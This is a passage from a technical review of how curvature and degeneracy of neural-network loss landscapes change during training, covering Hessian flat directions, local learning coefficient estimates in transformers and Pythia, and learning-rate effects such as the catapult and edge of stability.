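The training data can also make directions flat. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a few broad patterns account for most of the variation between images. Weights that respond only to rare, faint patterns have little effect on the loss. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simple linear model to predict how many directions should be steep. In one case, with about 100 input patterns and 9 independent outputs,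 the model predicted 900 steep directions. In a trained ReLU network, all but nine of the 900 steepest directions had almost no overlap with the directions that the linear model predicted to be flat, while the less steep directions overlapped almost completely with the predicted flat ones.

Raising all the scores by the same amount produces zeros at every point in training, so the number of these zeros can't grow. Rare input patterns are also present from the start, although the curvature along the matching directions can change with the weights. Rescaling symmetries add zeros as training converges, but these are usually a small share of the total. Flat directions present from the start can still slow training, as they do in a fixed bowl.

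## Measuring degeneracy by volume in transformers

A direction can have a Hessian eigenvalue of zero without being flat. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, yet a step of 1 raises it by 1. Counting near-zero eigenvalues does not distinguish this direction from one along which the loss never changes. Several groups have therefore measured degeneracy in transformers by volume, mainly with the LLC. Their results seem at first to contradict the 2018 claim, because the networks seem to become less degenerate during most of their learning.

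### The exponent of the low-loss volume

Take a ball around a solution w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less, because the power of ε outweighs them as ε shrinks. The formula comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

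The width of the low-loss region along each direction determines the exponent. If the loss is ½aw², the region reaches out to √(2ε/a), so its width is proportional to ε^½. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions therefore has a volume proportional to ε^(d/2) and an LLC of d/2. Along an exactly flat direction, the region spans the ball for any tolerance ε, so each such direction lowers the LLC by ½. If the loss is w⁴ along a direction, the width is proportional to ε^¼ and the direction contributes ¼ to the LLC. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the region narrows by a factor of 100 in the quadratic direction and 10 in the quartic one, and keeps its width in the flat one.

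| Loss, with the solution at zero | Zero eigenvalues of the Hessian | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | ¾ |
| w₁² | 1 | ½ |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | ¼ |

The losses w₁² and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ have the same LLC, but their Hessians have different numbers of zero eigenvalues at the solution. The Hessians of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero there, although the two losses have different LLCs.

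The curvature a affects only the constant c. A bowl with curvatures 10 and 10 and a bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.001 both have an LLC of 1, so a direction can become ten thousand times flatter without changing the LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the exact LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Hessian eigenvalues can change, since rescaling a weight changes the curvature along it.

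Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect stages. Bayesian learning weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain n examples. It favors the region around a solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. Bayesian learning favors the simpler solution until n reaches about 9,100, then abruptly switches to the more accurate one. SGD is not Bayesian learning, and how far the argument applies to it is an open question.

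### Estimating the LLC with a noisy walk

Nobody can directly measure the volume of a region in millions of dimensions. The standard estimator, by Edmund Lau and colleagues, instead lets the weights wander near w* and records how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. Each step is

w ← w − (s/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance s

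where s is the step size, g is the gradient on a batch, and γ is the strength of a pull back towards w*. The method is known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

A single quadratic direction, with loss ½aw², shows why this works. Without the pull, the noise gives the weight w a variance of 1/(nβa), so the loss averages 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any curvature a. The same calculation gives ¼ for a quartic direction and 0 for a flat one.

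The pull is necessary, since otherwise the weights would drift away along flat directions, but it changes what the estimator measures. A direction of curvature a now contributes

½ × a / (a + γ/(nβ))

so it counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and hardly at all if it is well below. The estimate therefore has a soft threshold, much like a count of Hessian eigenvalues. The settings in two studies show where this threshold lies. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a small language model and a regression transformer, while Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured the Pythia language models.

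| Model | nβ | γ | Threshold γ/(nβ) | Walks and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 22 | 100 or 200 | 5 or 9 | 20 walks of 200 steps |
| Regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 1 | 10 walks of 5,000 steps |
| Pythia | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 walks of 100 or 200 steps |

Hoogland and colleagues give two values of γ for the language model, one in the text and one in a table. With either value, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 adds almost nothing to the estimated LLC, although the exact LLC would count it in full. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the estimator resembles "expected sharpness", the average rise in loss when noise disturbs the weights.

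In theory, β should be 1/log n. For the million lines of text that Hoogland and colleagues sampled from, nβ would then be about 72,000 instead of 22, and the threshold would be thousands of times lower. They chose the smaller value because a large nβ requires tiny steps and so very long walks. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also notes that the sampler behaves better at temperatures other than the theoretical one, and studies how the choice of temperature affects the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues compare only estimates of the same model with the same settings, hoping that any error from the temperature stays roughly constant through training.

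Checkpoints saved partway through training pose a further problem. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a network that is still learning is not at one, so the walk can drift to lower loss. In a direction with slope g and no curvature, this subtracts (nβ)²g²/γ from the estimate. With the regression settings, a slope of 0.3 lowers it by about 6. Slopes tend to shrink as training converges, so this error alone could make the estimate rise. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull kept their estimates stable, but they have no theory for why the method should work away from minima. A companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, calls this use of the method "a slight sleight of hand" and suggests that the network may be at a minimum for part of the data.

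No formula exists for the true LLC of a transformer, but mathematicians have formulas for deep linear networks, so the estimator can be tested there. Urdshals and colleagues report that SGLD can match these formulas. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses them to build a benchmark for samplers, although computing the true value for generic weights becomes a bottleneck in larger networks.

### Stages in two small transformers

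Hoogland and colleagues' language model had about 3 million weights in two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. It learned to predict the next token in a subset of the Pile, a large text collection. The regression transformer, which had about 50,000 weights, received a series of pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise and had to predict y for each new x.

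Hoogland and colleagues divided each model's training into five stages, with boundaries at the plateaus of the LLC curve. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure, and found significant ones in the first four stages of both models.

| Model and steps | LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 0–900 | Rises | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language, 900–6,500 | Rises | Uses word position and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
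| Language, 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language, 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Completes a circuit for continuing repeated sequences |
| Regression, 0–1,000 | Rises | Predicts about zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| Regression, 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression, 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Many normalisation weights near the output go to zero |
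| Regression, 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |

The behavioural measurements fit these boundaries well. At the end of the first stage, the language model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible using only the current token. Removing its information about word position made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss after that. The circuit that formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000 lets the model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. For example, in a passage from Harry Potter, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

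The loss curve of the language model doesn't show these boundaries. In the regression model, it shows those at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

A rising LLC means the network is becoming less degenerate. The LLC rose while both networks were acquiring their main abilities, apart from a short dip in the language model. The companion post interprets stages where the LLC rises as the formation of new structure, and stages where it falls as a kind of compression, in which the network finds a simpler way to do what it already does. It calls the language model's dip "mysterious".

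The compression in the regression model is easier to explain. Each normalisation weight multiplies one component of the network's internal signal. Once that weight is zero, changing the later weights that act on this component doesn't affect the output. If the component feeds five later weights, this adds five flat directions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall in the LLC. Over the same period, the network continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

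This is good evidence that a transformer can gain flat directions during training. But the LLC began to fall only after 40,000 steps, when the network had already learned to use the examples in its input, so any slowing before that must have had another cause. The study also doesn't test whether the later flattening slowed training or merely happened while the loss was near its lowest value.

### Can the LLC rise while flat directions accumulate?

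Some of the apparent conflict with the 2018 claim comes from differing definitions. Suppose training splits 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.1 into 500 with a curvature of 20 and 500 with a curvature of 0.001. With the regression settings, their contribution to the estimated LLC rises from about 45 to about 238, but the number of directions with a curvature below 0.01 also rises, from 0 to 500. The exact LLC stays at 500 because no direction is ever completely flat.

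A rising LLC estimate therefore doesn't rule out a growing number of very flat directions. It mostly reflects how many directions have steepened past a threshold between 1 and 10. Whether the loss landscape appears to be getting steeper also depends on the measure, since the Hessian's curvature was already falling in the middle of the regression run while the LLC still rose.

If the estimates can be trusted, other differences are in the networks themselves. Degeneracy reversed direction in both models, but steady accumulation would have moved it only one way. In the regression transformer, degeneracy decreased through the main period of learning and grew afterwards. This conflicts with the 2018 account, in which flat directions build up while the loss is falling and slow its decline. Theories that describe training as a passage between saddle points also do not explain the stages in which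 complexity falls, because they predict that networks become steadily more complex.

### Larger language models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The LLC rose smoothly in all but the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million weights. None of the larger models showed the long fall seen in the regression transformer. Pythia training runs to step 143,000, but they left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because training appeared unstable, so they could have missed a late fall.

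The absolute LLC estimates are implausibly low, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. A model with 6.9 billion weights and no degeneracy would have an LLC of 3.45 billion, so if the estimates were taken literally, nearly every direction would be flat. The high threshold explains at least some of this, because a direction with a curvature well below 10 adds almost nothing to the estimate.

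To check the estimates in another way, Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models. Rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values is safe only if the rounded weights remain in the low-loss region, so a smaller region calls for finer rounding. Their argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the rise in loss that one is willing to accept. They set ε at 0.5 and found the coarsest rounding that stayed within it. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the precision needed grew in a straight line with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

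This supports the trend in the estimates but not their size. With an LLC of 500, the formula would give Pythia-6.9B less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, far less than any real compression scheme achieves. The formula leaves out constants and strictly applies only to very small ε. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC and the precision both increase with training time, as many other quantities do, and the fits leave out some checkpoints.

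In the same study, Urdshals and colleagues also ran a simpler test that doesn't require the LLC. They added random noise to the weights until the loss rose by 0.5. When the noise was proportional to the size of each weight, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, which suggests that models do become more sensitive as they train. When the noise had the same absolute size for every weight, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights change in size during training.

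### When the walk leaves the neighbourhood

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the most detailed criticism of the estimator in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They tested it on Pythia-1B's ability to close nested brackets. With the standard settings of a widely used software library, 160-step walks moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size. None of the 48 walks ended in the region where the model still made nearly the same predictions. The estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, which is impossible for a true LLC.

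The cause is mostly accumulated noise. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight in the model. Keeping the walk local would take a pull of about γ = 700,000. With nβ = 636, as in some of these tests, a pull that strong would raise the curvature threshold to about 1,100, and the loss would have almost no influence on where the walk goes.

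The results of Ji and colleagues make it doubtful that LLC estimates for large models describe the immediate surroundings of the weights. But they didn't rerun the Pythia measurements of Urdshals and colleagues, who used a stronger pull than the library's and adapted the step size to each weight, or test models as small as those of Hoogland and colleagues. Even if the estimates don't describe those surroundings, they may still be informative. In Pythia-1B, they rose and fell with how accurately the model's internal signals encoded the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which none of the local measurements did.

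Ji and colleagues made their own measurements without the walk. They estimated the full spectrum of the Fisher matrix, the Hessian of a measure of how much the model's predictions change, for each of 144 parts of the model at 154 checkpoints. They could then calculate the result an ideal sampler would give at any threshold if the surface were quadratic. Each tenfold reduction in the threshold multiplied this result by about 4 at first, and later by 7 or 8, whereas it would have leveled off if the model had a definite number of constrained directions. The number of constrained directions in a language model therefore depends on the threshold, just as a count of flat directions does.

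Even the direction of change in curvature can depend on the scale used to measure it. On a fixed scale, the total curvature of every part of the model fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late in the run. Ji and colleagues also measured seven parts relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint, and six of them had more curvature at the end of training than at the start. The first scale measures the effect of changing the weights by a fixed amount, and the second by a fixed percentage. The fixed scale is the relevant one for the speed of plain SGD, because the learning rate multiplies the gradient regardless of the size of the weight. These measurements cover only bracket matching, not the loss on ordinary text.

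### Measuring degeneracy by how fast curvature disappears

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) proposes measuring degeneracy without a noisy walk, using how fast the curvature along a direction disappears as the weights approach a solution. Let t be the weights' remaining distance from a perfect fit to the data. A direction is "dead" if the mismatch between the model's predictions and the data shrinks as t^(2k) with k of at least 2. It then adds 1/(2k) to the LLC, and Shirodkar proves that its curvature in the Fisher matrix falls as t^(2(k−1)). For example, the loss w⁴ has k = 2 and curvature 12w², which falls from 0.12 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.0012 at a distance of 0.01. A direction that merely has low curvature would keep the same value at both distances. Measuring this rate could therefore separate true degeneracy from low curvature, which neither a single Hessian nor a sampler with a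 high threshold can do.

Shirodkar tested the predicted rate in small two-layer networks with several activation and loss functions. The measured exponents were between 1.90 and 2.07; the predicted value was 2. But the networks followed a path that Shirodkar had constructed to approach a degenerate point. The experiment therefore confirms how curvature disappears along such a path, but does not show whether or when ordinary training takes one. A follow-up, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), applies the method to vision transformers and other networks, but it too works only where a dead direction has already formed.

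The predicted rate is also less useful in transformers, which have shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it. If every layer has a shortcut, the rate drops to zero and the signal disappears at leading order. The predictions for whole training runs don't hold for standard Adam, the optimizer that most language models use or closely follow, so Shirodkar designed a modified version for which they do.

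## Experiments that vary the learning rate

The Hessian and volume studies mostly observe a training run, while experiments that vary the learning rate alter it. Two copies of a network that start from the same weights and are trained on the same data can end up in parts of the landscape with very different curvature only because one takes larger steps. Researchers have used such experiments to divide training into stages according to sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

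### The stability limit

The two-weight bowl diverged once the learning rate η passed 2 divided by its largest curvature. The same limit applies to any positive curvature λ. The slope of ½λw² is λw, so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means λ is below 2/η.

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, and after 50 steps the weight is at about 0.5% of its original distance from the minimum. If λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as it started.

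In a network with many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, as long as the loss surface is close to quadratic. As the learning rate increases, the steepest direction reaches the stability limit first. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 has a factor of 0.9999 and is still far from that limit. Stability experiments therefore reveal a lot about the steepest directions and very little about the flattest.

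### Starting above the limit

A quadratic bowl would explode at any learning rate above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at the start of training. Real networks often survive this. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how with a network simple enough to solve. It has two lists of n weights, u and v, and its output is f = (u·v)/√n. The target is zero, so the loss is ½f². The curvature is λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, and gradient descent changes f and λ as follows:

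f ← (1 − ηλ + ηⲠf²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

(In the first line, the last term inside the bracket is η² times f²/n.) If ηλ is between 2 and 4, the output grows in size at first. The curvature barely moves, because its change is proportional to f²/n and n is large. Once f² is comparable to n, the curvature starts to fall quickly, since ηλ − 4 is negative. It drops below 2/η and the output can then shrink to zero. For example, with n = 1,000, η = 1 and a starting curvature of 3, the equations give:

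| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ (limit: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 3 | −7.9 | 31 | 2.98 |
| 5 | −25.5 | 326 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 25.9 | 336 | 1.80 |
| 7 | −3.3 | 5.4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In what Lewkowycz and colleagues named the catapult effect, the loss rises sharply and the weights then settle in a flatter region of the loss landscape. The effect does not require noise from minibatch sampling, and in practical networks it ends within about the first hundred steps.

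In the model, the curvature stays about constant early in training if the learning rate is below 2/λ₀. A catapult occurs between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and training diverges above 4/λ₀. In experiments with ReLU networks, the upper boundary was closer to 12/λ₀. In these experiments, curvature means the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which is similar to the sharpness when the network is wide.

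Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested whether reaching the flatter region improved test accuracy. They trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with unusually many channels per layer, on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates. After 12,000 steps, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate above 2/λ₀ (about 0.14) and close to 12/λ₀. It dropped sharply at higher rates.

Comparing runs after the same number of steps favours large learning rates, because small steps don't take the weights as far. So the team repeated the experiment with 3,360/η steps for each learning rate, or 33,600 steps at η = 0.1 and 3,360 at η = 1. They then trained every network for another 4,800 steps at a learning rate of 0.035, so that all finished with the same amount of noise. The best learning rate was still above 0.14. In a plainer convolutional network, however, large learning rates lost their advantage under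 the same control. Accuracy was level almost up to the largest usable learning rate and had no relation to curvature. The catapult is well supported as an account of early curvature, but its benefit for test accuracy seems to depend on the network.

### Why sharpness climbs and then hovers

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set at a constant learning rate η. When the sharpness started below the limit of 2/η, it tended to climb to about that value, a process called progressive sharpening. It then oscillated there, in a regime called the edge of stability, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased overall.

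Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, split this behaviour into four phases that repeat in a cycle.

| Phase | Sharpness | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| I | Below 2/η and rising | Falls |
| II | Above 2/η and often still rising | The error along the steepest direction starts to grow exponentially |
| III | Above 2/η but falling | May rise |
| IV | Below 2/η | Falls quickly, back to about its level before phase III |

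Their explanation starts from the output layer. In two-layer linear networks, deeper fully connected networks and a ResNet18, the total size of the output weights rose and fell with the sharpness at most steps. Gradient descent changes the squared size of these weights in proportion to −(f − y)f, averaged over the examples, where f is the network's output and y is the label. If y = 1 and f = 0.5, this expression equals +0.25, so the output weights grow and the sharpness rises too. Once the oscillations have raised f to 3, the expression equals −6 and the weights shrink.

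This explains both the climb and the reversal, but the argument is partly heuristic. Li and colleagues assume the link between output weights and sharpness, and they assume that the steepest direction turns slowly. They give a fuller proof only for two-layer linear networks, and that proof also relies on assumptions. Their main example trains on 1,000 images with squared error and no batch noise.

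A more general explanation, from Alex Damian and colleagues, is self-stabilisation. Meterez and colleagues summarise it as an effect of the cubic terms of the loss, which a quadratic bowl lacks. The made-up loss ½yx² has such a term. Its curvature along x is y, and its slope along y is ½x², so each step lowers y by ½ηx². With η = 0.1, this is a negligible 0.000005 when x = 0.01 but 5 when x = 10. Suppose the rest of the training loss keeps pushing y up. When y passes 20, x swings more and more widely until the swings pull y back below 20, and then they die down.

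Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, tested training with the largest steps that don't ruin the run. Their method doubles or halves the step size until the loss stays just within a limit that allows temporary rises. They applied it to image classifiers, using 5,000 training images at a time and no batch noise. The product of step size and sharpness was usually above 2 from the start, so these runs had no long climb towards the edge.

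In some of the runs, the sharpness fell to 2/K, where K is the number of classes (0.2 for ten classes). Galli and colleagues proved that this is the lowest sharpness possible with the squared-error loss they used. Several networks then got stuck there for many steps, with the gradient almost zero although the training loss was still high. At least some of these points were saddles. Limiting the step size to K, which keeps 2/η from going below 2/K, let the networks settle in slightly sharper regions and learn successfully.

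In this case, a very flat part of the landscape did slow training. But oversized steps had carried the networks there early on, and the evidence concerns the largest eigenvalues rather than a gradual build-up of near-zero ones.

### Four regimes in one run

The catapult belongs to the first steps of training and the edge of stability to the later ones. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, put them into a single sequence of four regimes:

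1. An early transient, lasting a few steps, in which loss and sharpness can change drastically.
2. Saturation, in which the sharpness stays about constant, usually at a lower level than at the start.
3. Progressive sharpening.
4. The edge of stability.

With the logarithmic loss, the sharpness instead peaks and then decreases at the end of training, staying below 2/η. The early transient and saturation regimes are much shorter than the other two and are clearly visible only on a logarithmic time axis.

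Li and colleagues' scheme covers less of the run than Kalra and Barkeshli's, but in more detail. Their phase I includes progressive sharpening, and training passes repeatedly through all four of their phases within what Kalra and Barkeshli treat as a single regime. Their scheme also begins with rising sharpness, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli often saw sharpness fall first.

Kalra and Barkeshli were mainly interested in how the learning rate and the network's shape affect the early transient. To compare networks, they multiplied the learning rate by the initial sharpness, c = ηλ₀. A quadratic bowl becomes unstable at c = 2. Two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error had much higher limits in their first ten steps:

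| Network | Loss first rises at c = | Sharpness first rises at c = | Training diverges above c = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.8 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| 10 layers, 128 channels | 36.8 | 39.4 | 48.5 |

In the deeper, narrower network, the loss rose only once the learning rate reached 18 times the bowl's limit. The first steps moved such networks directly to a flatter region, so a catapult was unnecessary. In very wide networks, the loss began to rise at about c = 2, as Lewkowycz and colleagues predicted, and this threshold increased steadily as the networks became deeper or narrower. Setting the network's initial output to zero removed the trend. Much of the early flattening therefore seems to come from random initial outputs that are large compared with the labels.

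The learning rate also affects the sharpness during saturation. In seven-layer convolutional networks, it had little effect on sharpness below c = 2. Sharpness dropped substantially as c increased from about 2 to 8, and stayed low above 8.

A catapult can happen without the network crossing a barrier into a separate valley. For a range of learning rates, the loss never rose above its starting value along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after the catapult, even though it did rise above that value during training. This is another reason not to infer a barrier from a rise in the training loss.

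A network can miss one or more of the four regimes because of how its initial weights are set. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2025) reports the regimes in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers trained on Wikipedia text. But fully connected networks with large initial weights never reached the edge of stability, even after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁵. The early drop in sharpness was also absent at small learning rates in networks with a different scaling of weights and learning rates, designed to let very wide networks keep learning new features.

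### Sharpness in language models

For years, most measurements of sharpness came from networks with around ten million weights. Finding the largest eigenvalue takes many Hessian-vector products, and some of the software that speeds up large transformers can't compute them. The Meta-led team behind *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* replaced the eigenvalue with critical sharpness:

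λ_c = 2/η_c

where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. To find it, they take the step that training is about to make and double or halve its length until they have one length that lowers the loss and one that raises it. They then narrow the gap by repeatedly testing the midpoint. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

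On a quadratic surface with plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues:

λ_c = Σ c_i²λ_i / Σ c_i²

Here c_i is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. Critical sharpness can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient points along that eigenvalue's eigenvector. As in the four-direction bowl, it can change just because the gradient turns. This may have happened in the team's tests on small image classifiers. Without batch noise, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly level and then jumped to the stability limit.

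The team next trained GPT-style transformers on web text with AdamW. For these optimisers, the relevant Hessian is the one after Adam's rescaling, and momentum raises the limit to

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ the momentum setting. At the common value of β₁ = 0.9, this is about 38/η. The learning rate followed a schedule that is popular for language models, with a warmup in which it rises, a long stable phase, and a final decay. The sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit through the stable phase, and rose again during the decay. Critical sharpness behaved in the same way, although in the stable phase it oscillated somewhat below the limit.

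The largest model in the study is OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights and public checkpoints. Its critical sharpness dropped rapidly at the start of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, then kept rising through the rest of pre-training and a further stage of training on 50 billion selected tokens. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a model of practical size.

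It is hard to tell why sharpness rose, because the learning rate was falling almost the whole time. After 2,000 steps of warmup, the learning rate followed a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens. Training stopped at 4 trillion, when the learning rate was about 19% of its peak, so the stability limit had risen roughly fivefold. In the later stage, the learning rate fell to zero and the limit rose without bound. Sharpness could have risen because the limit did or for some other reason, and the measurements would look the same. The GPT-style runs support the first explanation, since their sharpness stopped rising while the learning rate was constant.

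### How close language models are to the edge

With small batches, the stability limit depends on more than the largest eigenvalue. Each batch has its own Hessian, and a step that is safe on average can be far too long for a particular batch. Suppose the curvature along some direction has mean λ and variance v between examples. With independent batches of B examples, each step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by

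(1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B

apart from a constant contribution from gradient noise. This factor stays below 1 only if η is below 2λ/(λ² + v/B). For λ = 1 and v = 99, that gives:

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 |
| 2,000 | 1.91 |

When batches are small, instability comes from the differences between them, and doubling the batch size doubles the largest stable learning rate. Once batches are large, doubling their size barely changes this limit, which is close to 2/λ.

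Meterez and colleagues used this contrast to find out which limit matters in their 150-million-weight language model. At the checkpoints where they had estimated spectra, they again trained on frozen Gauss–Newton bowls for up to 10% of the run, this time with Adam's rescaling frozen too. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4 in every combination, except those that would have made the batch smaller than one sequence. They ran each combination ten times, shuffling the data differently each time, and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100.

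The main runs used a decaying learning rate. With batches of 1 and 64, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size left a run about as stable as before, as expected if noise causes the instability. With batches of 1,024, whether a run diverged depended only on whether the learning rate exceeded a cutoff, so the instability was deterministic. Halving the learning rate always restored stability, so no model's learning rate was more than twice its stable limit.

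The test depends on some choices. With Adam's rescaling frozen, a rare token or an almost inactive neuron could cause an enormous step, and nearly every combination diverged until the team removed the most extreme 1% of sequences. The result also comes from only one model size.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, applied a shorter test to many more runs. They used over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. (Meterez and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study as going up to 1.7 billion.) From each checkpoint, they simulated training on a local quadratic approximation of the loss, using learning rates around the real one. Training was at the edge of stability at most checkpoints, because the simulation stayed bounded at learning rates below the real one and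 diverged at rates just above it.

A large cut in the learning rate or a smaller batch took training away from the edge. After a large enough cut, the network never returned to the edge during the run, but after smaller cuts it sometimes sharpened until it was back there. This sharpening supports the cautious reading of OLMo-2, because it shows a language model becoming sharper in response to a lower learning rate. In the smallest model, training was at the edge for much more of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with batches of 256. Below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed bounded after the early phase at every learning rate tested.

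Meterez and colleagues argue that the edge still exists at small batch sizes and that the simulations were too short to detect it. They say the simulations lasted at most 50 steps, which is very little data when batches are small. An instability that grows by 2% per step increases less than threefold in 50 steps, but by a factor of more than 10²⁷ in 3,200. Varying only the learning rate also can't distinguish noise-driven instability from deterministic instability. The explanation is plausible and fits their own results, but nobody has yet run the longer test on the models that Cai and colleagues trained.

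Cai and colleagues also found slightly negative curvature throughout training. After warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Even this much negative curvature would make training on a quadratic approximation of the loss diverge at any learning rate. Real training stays stable, so the loss surface must curve upwards again further from the current weights. Negative curvature was stronger in some of Meterez and colleagues' checkpoints, where it matched or exceeded the largest positive curvature in size after Adam's rescaling. They suspect that nearly inactive neurons are the cause.

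### Sharp at the top, flat in the bulk

Sharpness can rise while flat directions accumulate, because sharpness is only the largest eigenvalue, while flat directions correspond to the many eigenvalues near zero. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 10 to 20 while 200 others fall from 0.05 to 0.001, the sharpness doubles and the number of eigenvalues below 0.01 increases by 200. If those 200 instead rose from 0.001 to 0.05, the sharpness would still double, but there would be 200 fewer flat directions. The stability limit doesn't constrain the eigenvalues near zero either, because it is far above them. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, which is 20,000 times a flatness threshold of 0.01.

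Progressive sharpening also can't easily explain the slowdown in *Comparing Dynamics*. Steep directions slow progress along flat ones mainly by forcing a lower learning rate, but those runs used a constant learning rate.

Few experiments have followed both ends of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues come closest, because they estimated full spectra and tested stability at the same checkpoints. The spectra changed little in the second half of training, although the team also saw signs of renewed sharpening as the learning rate decayed. With three checkpoints per run, this is a weak test of whether the two ends move together. Ghorbani and colleagues found more eigenvalues near zero in a ResNet-32 after a cut in the learning rate, while Cai and colleagues found that a cut made some of their language models sharper. Seeing both changes in one network would be a clear example of a landscape becoming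 sharper and flatter at once, but the two studies used different networks and optimisers, so their results can't simply be combined.

It is also uncertain whether the learning rate shifts the ageing regime. Kalra and Barkeshli varied the learning rate widely and measured loss and sharpness, but did not measure how far the weights moved. The four main experiments in *Comparing Dynamics* used one learning rate per network and did not track sharpness. The boundaries t₁ and t₂ therefore can't be matched to the start of progressive sharpening or the edge of stability.

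In a fixed bowl, relaxation times are proportional to 1/η, so halving the learning rate should make every stage take twice as many steps and leave the boundaries between stages unchanged when plotted against ηt. Lewkowycz and colleagues saw roughly this in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the test-accuracy curves plotted against ηt nearly coincided for all but the highest learning rate. Ageing may well follow the same rule at low learning rates. At learning rates above 2/λ₀, the first steps can move the network to a flatter region, and there is no reason to expect the same rescaling to hold. Measuring displacement in one network at several learning rates, on both sides of 2/λ₀, would show whether the ageing stage only stretches in time or changes with the landscape.

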